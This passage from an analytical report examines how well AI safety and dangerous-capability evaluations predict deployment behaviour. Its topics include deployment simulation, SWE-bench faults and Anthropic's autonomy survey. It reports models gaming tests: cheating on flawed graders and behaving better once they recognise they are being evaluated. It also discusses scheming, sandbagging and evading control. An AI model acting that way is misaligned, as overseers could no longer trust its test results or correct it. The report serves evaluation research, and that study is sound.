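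Typical errors were much smaller. Across the three launches, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and forecasts correlated 0.91 with real rates on a logarithmic scale. However, much of that correlation must come from some behaviours always being far more common than others, a pattern the previous model's rates would also show.

Several of the real rates are based on very few cases. GPT-5.1's extremism rate of 2 per 100,000 amounts to about four replies in 200,000 conversations. The typical week-to-week variation within a single deployment was also larger than the typical difference between one model and the next, although changes to OpenAI's system instructions may account for some of the weekly variation.

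The same GPT-5 graders labelled the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because a grader that is too strict will be too strict on both. But any deception the graders can't recognise will go unlabelled in both, so the study measures only how well simulation predicts what OpenAI's graders will flag.

OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since it invented the method, holds the private data and chose the baselines. The team did disclose two mistakes whose correction made simulation look worse. News coverage could easily leave readers with a rosier picture. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the 92% and 54% success rates but left out the method's failure to beat a forecast of no change and its 21-fold miss. Outside checking is only starting. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with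 OpenAI* set out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, beginning in early December 2026.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Williams and colleagues also measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or real use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

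These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, rather than what it recognised during the task. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It recognised 99.9% of transcripts from AIME, a mathematics competition, but recognising a maths test gives a model no obvious reason to answer differently.

The model's written reasoning during the task is more relevant evidence. The team searched it for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or check the model. They found it in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) and 76% from tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring), but in only 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 27% of the scheming transcripts, mostly from a single test about sabotaging safety research. The team found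 none in 8 of the 15 scheming tests.

A model that writes "this is a test" might have behaved the same way if it hadn't noticed. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Anthropic has tried this by suppressing a model's internal patterns that represent being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. In a later system card, quoted on Ivanov's forum page, Anthropic reported that suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the others and random controls had much smaller effects. At least for these models, recognising the test seems to have made the results look better than they should.

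OpenAI has found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap was largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work, giving the lab a false alarm.

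Newer models may behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

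Anthropic's measurements leave open how much evaluation awareness changes its models' behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, where a judge connected the model's internal awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell how to adjust the audit's results. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen within months from near zero to almost the American level.

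All this makes falling rates of misbehaviour on tests harder to interpret. In early December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may well be more honest, but they may also have become better at recognising tests, in which case the improvement may not carry over to deployment.

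Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, though. The prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI thinks its tests of this kind largely avoid evaluation awareness. A realistic test can still predict badly if its prompts are unrepresentative of deployment.

### Public conversations and the comparison with Petri

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real use.

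The forecasts were rough but informative. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. In the main study, which used three of these models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. The WildChat results are better than one might expect, given the age of the conversations and that 3% of them contain only a greeting.

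WildChat predicted behaviour far less accurately in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. They report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. However, they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures must therefore use different averages, and a few very large misses may account for much of the 37. Larger errors in these categories still make sense, since short chats from 2023 contain little of the tool use in which these failures arise.

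Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing alignment, which generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Fifteen models from four labs replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked these 11 almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of 55 pairs.

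The two methods may agree because everyday conversations reveal a general disposition that carries over to serious situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score might mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or badly judged refusals, in which case both methods would be measuring general model quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The second seems at least as likely, because models improved over time on both measures, so anything that separates newer models from older ones would produce some agreement.

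If both methods track general quality, Petri's overall score adds little to a general quality measure for ranking models, although its individual transcripts could still reveal dangerous behaviour that would never appear in WildChat. The agreement between the rankings doesn't show that either method predicts rare, high-stakes misconduct, because neither ranking was compared with any. The OpenAI judge, GPT-5.4, may also favour OpenAI models. Replacing it with the older o3 barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out this bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

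### Agents are harder to forecast

Simulating an agent is difficult because its next step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the lab wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. They gave this model the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When asked to tell real endings from simulated ones, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, which is almost chance.

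That shows the simulations look realistic to one model. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. Forecasting how a new agent will behave is a harder test. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with what happened.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. According to the company, improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Evaluations need this kind of evidence, but OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring at about the same time, so the contribution of any one change is hard to isolate.

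OpenAI has since put more emphasis on monitoring agents in use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes several layers of automated monitoring of internal use, and people who respond to the findings. The company tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Records from this monitoring could supply the real outcomes that evaluations of agents have lacked. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, presents fixed evaluations as a way to measure known risks, alongside monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing.

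### What adversarial prompts are still good for

The evidence undermines the use of adversarial prompts to forecast how often a model will misbehave. If the failure rate on a set of these prompts falls from 9% to 1%, the new model handles those prompts better, but the lab can't be confident that users will see fewer failures, let alone a ninth as many. Even the previous model's failure rates in deployment are a better starting point for a forecast, and simulation may improve on them for behaviours that are about to change.

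Stress-testing for rare failures is a different use of evaluations, and these results don't count against it. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Testers who write the most dangerous requests they can think of have a better chance, and one confirmed case is reason enough to investigate, however rare the failure is.

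Williams and colleagues didn't measure how well Challenging Prompts work as a stress test, so labs shouldn't assume they work well. A stress test has to be hard enough to make models fail. Four models in a row had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts while real failures continued, so those prompts need replacing whether labs use them for stress testing or to predict behaviour in deployment.

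## How well have dangerous-capability evaluations predicted danger?

Researchers rarely have data on real harm to compare with the scores from dangerous-capability evaluations, so they have used more direct evidence, such as laboratory trials or what models do to real software. The few checks of this kind found that some evaluations overstated how dangerous models were and others understated it.

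### Apollo's check of its own early warnings

The clearest check of precursor evaluations is Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). In May 2024, Apollo built two sets of tests for abilities it expected a model to need in order to scheme. One set tested whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and edit the filter. The other set tested whether a model could keep track of what someone else knew. In one of these tasks, the model had to order supplies for a party without letting the user learn the baby's sex. Apollo based its assessment in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card on these tests.

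In December 2024, Apollo published evaluations of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. Apollo could then check whether the earlier tests had predicted results on the later ones. It ran each of 22 models 100 times on each evaluation. Every task had easy, medium and hard versions, and the easier versions gave the model more help.

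A lab would like to say that a model scoring below some threshold on the precursors will not score above some threshold for scheming. Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high, up to 0.85, that the claim was almost trivial. With many of the more useful pairs, some models schemed despite scoring below the precursor threshold.

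Apollo also checked the order in which the abilities appeared. If the precursors come first, models should score higher on them than on scheming. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo then used regression to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but the precursors explained little of the variation. Apollo called the easy versions, which predicted best, somewhat useful and the hard versions neutral or actively misleading. It judged the overall reliability clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. Even the result for the easy versions overstates how useful such tests would be in practice, because nobody could have known in advance which versions would predict best.

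The hard versions probably failed because many depended on a single unexpected insight. Without a hint, a model has little reason to suspect that something is altering its output, so even very capable models didn't check and scored zero. A test can't separate models if nearly all of them score zero, just as it can't if nearly all of them score near the maximum. The zeros are more dangerous, because a lab could take them as reassurance, so making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it a better warning.

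The criterion, which was another evaluation rather than real harm, may be partly to blame. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests mix ability with tendency, so a model that could scheme but doesn't would score low. General capability correlated 0.82 with the precursors but only 0.41 with the scheming tests.

Those figures also suggest that measuring the precursors may tell a lab little more about scheming than a general benchmark would, though Apollo didn't test this. General capability alone would explain about 17% of the variation in scheming scores. If the precursors also correlated 0.41 with scheming, adding them would raise that to only about 19%.

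Apollo presents this as a small piece of evidence from one set of tests, and the models all date from before July 2025. It advises testing the dangerous capability directly wherever possible, and building a precursor only when that can't be done.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

Biology tests for AI consist mostly of questions, and by early 2025 models were answering them better than specialists. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). If such scores predict danger, beginners with access to these models should do much better at laboratory work than beginners without it.

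Two studies gave models of that generation to novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested the novices on questions and computer tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
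| Setting | On screen | Hands-on laboratory work |
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Main models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others from 2025 | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others from 2025, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks |
| Control group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
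| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the participants, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus. The models had no safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

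Only nine people finished all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Completion was so rare that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial still provided evidence about effects as large as people had expected. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports 77 people's predictions of the trial's result. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial's results make a 15-point gap very unlikely. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%.

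Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A higher share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may have helped, but the benchmark scores had suggested a much larger benefit.

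Even in on-screen tasks, people did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. A further problem in the laboratory was that a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

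Hands-on skill may have been a smaller obstacle than the trial's original data suggested, though many readers took the trial as proof that it was the main one. In the AI group, 56 people had requested the right materials for one task and only 12 completed it, a success rate of 21%. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

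Much of the trouble came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped badly with poorly written questions. They can't show that the people who chose wrongly would otherwise have succeeded. SecureBio, where some of the team work, also helps to build biology tests for AI, so it has a stake in how those tests are judged. But the mistakes appear in the transcripts, and they make the trial much less reassuring about current models than about those of 2025. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, warns more generally against relying on attackers' inexperience in the lab.

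After showing their forecasters the first result, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat with 2026 models would find. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. The forecasters answered before the transcripts were reanalyzed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials of more advanced models as yet to be done.

The delay is partly because trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that labs use in between.

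The trial is evidence against using a high biology score to estimate how much a model helps a beginner. Labs can still reasonably use the score to decide which models to put through a trial, such as those that outperform virologists. Labs used to argue that a model that did worse than experts posed little risk. That may well have been true, but no comparable study has checked it, and this trial included only models that did well. Labs can also learn little from the trial about what a team of trained biologists could do with the same models.

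### Hacking tests and real software

Many cybersecurity evaluations are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a specially prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Researchers can check the results against performance on real software, which is a better criterion than any available in biology because they can legally search it for flaws and its owners publish many of the flaws they fix.

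Early comparisons suggested that staged challenges overstated what models could do. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) cites a finding from CVE-Bench, the benchmark OpenAI later dropped, that models succeeded 3.5 to 6 times as often on staged challenges as on known flaws in real applications. It also cites a 2025 study in which AI agents found 9 vulnerabilities and human testers found 49, although this comparison depends on how many people were looking.

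Part of the exaggeration comes from shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced how six models reached their flags on several benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, the models typically retrieved the flag in 36% of runs, and only 62% of those successes were genuine. Across the benchmarks, 89% of genuine successes involved exploiting a flaw, compared with 42% of shortcuts. A pass rate that counts both equally is a poor guide to how a model would do against a system with no shortcut.

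Other tests underestimated what models could do. GPT-4 Turbo, which was already in use, exploited only 5% of one class of flaws in CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark. A project that gave the same model better tools raised that to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites this case as evidence that capability scores are only lower bounds.

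Some developers acknowledge the gap. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, says that its tests give too little weight to long, coordinated attacks and that a fuller evaluation would include training the model to attack.

The best-documented comparison with real software concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in April 2026 because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many hacking tests. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes the similarity to some testers having used an early version of Mythos Preview and to many of the tests being nearly saturated. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index on which Mythos Preview was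 about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5).

Results on real software broadly agree with the harder tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help. Earlier models could rarely produce exploits this serious, according to Epoch AI. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

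The rise in recorded vulnerabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's partners were searching much harder than before. Anthropic had offered them up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools, but those tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find.

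The index and the vulnerability counts also measure different abilities. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, whereas the counts show how many flaws people and models have found. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The Firefox result matches the exploit tests more closely, but it comes from the company that built the model. There are too few models to calculate a meaningful correlation between hacking scores and real results. At most, the evidence shows that Mythos Preview was a large advance that was visible in the harder exploit tests but not in the saturated ones.

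Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents built by Armadin, a company that tests clients' defences, beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Armadin's team already considered those benchmarks "useless". Armadin sells an alternative, but Epoch's analysis partly supports its complaint.

Whether a hacking test overstates or understates danger seems to depend on what its designers left out. Staged challenges omit much of what makes real systems hard to hack, which inflates scores. Poor tools lower scores, and a low ceiling caps them. One test can have both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Overstating danger can lead a lab to restrict a model unnecessarily, while understating it can lead the lab to release a model without the protections it needs.

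Even this evidence does not show actual harm. Defenders found many of the counted vulnerabilities, which made the software safer. The lack of a disaster after April also doesn't show that the harder tests overestimated the danger, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model to prevent one.

### Dangers that nobody has checked

For several dangers, there doesn't appear to be any published comparison of test scores with even a realistic substitute for the harm.

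The novice trial covered only biology, so it did not test chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its results may not carry over to fields where materials are harder to obtain. Evidence is also missing on expert attackers, including in biology. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

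No one has publicly checked tests of AI self-improvement against the pace of research either. This gap should be the easiest to close, because the outcome occurs inside the labs. OpenAI could compare successive models' scores on its debugging test with how much each model sped up the company's experiments. It wouldn't have to wait for anyone to be harmed, though it would have to separate each model's contribution from the effects of extra computing power and staff.

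Evaluations of whether a model could copy itself, evade control or sabotage its developers are the hardest to check, because a trial with human volunteers would be little help. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model acting alone might use abilities that its testers never drew out. Nobody has therefore tested whether a low score in this area predicts low danger, and the model may have reasons to make that prediction wrong.

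## When have labs dropped evaluations, and what took their place?

OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped prominent evaluations in 2026 and explained why in some detail. Some of the tests were faulty, and models had become too capable for others. The replacements are often harder for outsiders to check, and OpenAI withdrew its support for one of them within months.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can solve real software problems. Each task is a problem that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already solved. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else.

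Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Labs soon reported scores on it with most major releases. The benchmark also served as a safety evaluation, because OpenAI used it to track and forecast autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework.

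By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

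In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, the developers behind one task had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covered only one of them. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

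The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones that o3 did not reliably solve. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, so models that had already reached 80.9% were closer to the benchmark's ceiling than their scores suggested.

The other problem was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which could account for up to six points of its score. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a parameter required by the hidden tests had appeared in Django 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different labs about every task, over 15 turns, and used a judge model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem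 description. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so outsiders can't tell how much contamination raised each model's score.

Unfair tests lower scores, while contamination raises them, most of all on the tasks with unfair tests. A model that has seen the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary function name those tests require. Gains near the top of the scale could therefore come mostly from exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

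Anthropic had been using part of the benchmark for a safety decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier that February, treats the 45 tasks that should take an engineer more than an hour as a checkpoint for autonomy. A model reaches the checkpoint by solving more than half of them, and Opus 4.6 fell just short, with an average of 21.24. If at least three of the 45 were impossible to pass, the model had solved more than half of the rest. This would have made little difference, because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the checkpoint, but in a decision that depended on the score, the same fault could have made a model seem safer than it was.

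### The replacement was faulty too

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro while it worked on new evaluations. It had checked Pro for contamination and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But it did not report checking whether Pro's tests were fair, although unfair tests were the first fault it had listed in Verified.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published some months later, reports that check. By then the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of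 the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

The second audit also found that some of Pro's tests are too lax, so an incomplete fix can pass. The first audit, of Verified, was unlikely to find this fault because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and tasks with lax tests would seldom be among them. Lax tests help to explain Pro's high scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must then have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, good guesses or memory.

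OpenAI retracted its recommendation. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, and this time named no existing benchmark as a substitute.

OpenAI could have suspected the problem in February. Pro's tasks, like Verified's, come from the history of real software projects, where developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to grade every possible solution. OpenAI later gave this as a cause of the faults in both. A lab choosing a successor should at least check it for each fault that led to its predecessor's retirement. In OpenAI's defence, it had called Pro imperfect and presented it as a stopgap, and it says that audits like the second one have recently become much easier because models can do more of the work. If it had recommended nothing, labs would have lost a common measure. But a stopgap can stay in use, as Pro did in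 Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which still listed it among the coding tests but no longer listed Verified.

### Anthropic's autonomy tests

Anthropic dropped its tests of automated AI research because models had become too good at them. At the beginning of 2026, its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic used a set of difficult research tasks to rule this out, reasoning that a model that couldn't do most of them wouldn't be good enough to work as a junior researcher. Passing them would be much weaker evidence that a model could do the job, which also involves long, vague projects and working with other people.

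Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks. In one, it had to speed up performance-critical code, with a threshold of 100 times the original speed. It reached 190 times with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300 times. On a broader suite of research tasks, Anthropic felt confident in ruling out the danger if a model scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. It still fell well short on the harder part of one task, which was to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold. It reported the results for completeness and said it would probably discontinue the tests.

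Passing scores on tests like these could also have served as a warning, and to some extent they did. Anthropic prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. The model also already had the security that the threshold required. But Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed it, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

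Survey respondents were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher if its tools were improved for three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely. It reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as none out of 16.

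METR reviewed this argument under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer people could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

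The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because the main question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated this as a minor issue, along with the small sample and the selective follow-up. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. One of the five didn't answer the question directly even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 people who thought replacement unlikely and one who didn't say.

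Anthropic had reason to contact those five, because several had contradicted themselves. Some had said that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. But people can also misread a question in a way that makes the model seem less capable than they think it is. Anthropic would not have contacted anyone who had done that, so the follow-up could only lower the apparent risk.

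METR also doubted the employees' judgment, because its earlier trials with software developers had found that people are poor at estimating how AI affects their own work. The 16 employees' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may reflect differences between their jobs, but it makes precise forecasting difficult.

Beyond the survey, METR objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

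METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but much of the evidence for it, including the record of public use, came after Anthropic released the model in February.

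### A new policy and new evidence

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP in the same month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, explains the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a yes-or-no decision about whether each model needed a given level of protection, so it had described its tests as ruling a threshold in or out. The new policy keeps thresholds but gives more weight to regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from all the company's models.

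The policy also replaced the threshold about entry-level researchers with two new ones. The first covers models with enough autonomy and access to sabotage important work. Anthropic accepts that several of its models already meet this threshold, so it doesn't need a test to rule that out. The second covers models that could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

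Replacing a whole research staff is a much higher bar than replacing a junior researcher, and Anthropic had just said that models would very likely cross the lower bar soon. A critic could reasonably say Anthropic was moving the goalposts. Anthropic would answer that it cares most about AI speeding up its own development, which the new threshold describes more directly, and that the sabotage threshold is stricter than the one it replaced. The change left the old research tasks testing for a threshold that no longer existed.

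| System card | Role of the old research tasks | Main evidence on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Reported for completeness | Survey of 16 staff |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Reported only to compare models | Staff experience, an index of benchmarks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Not run | Staff experience, CoBench, the index, testing by METR |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and didn't follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Five of the 18 answers were worrying, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The groups were small and made up differently, but a survey that gives such similar results for these two models has limited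 use. Anthropic now relied mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model, as judged by the officer responsible for the policy. It conceded that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgment.

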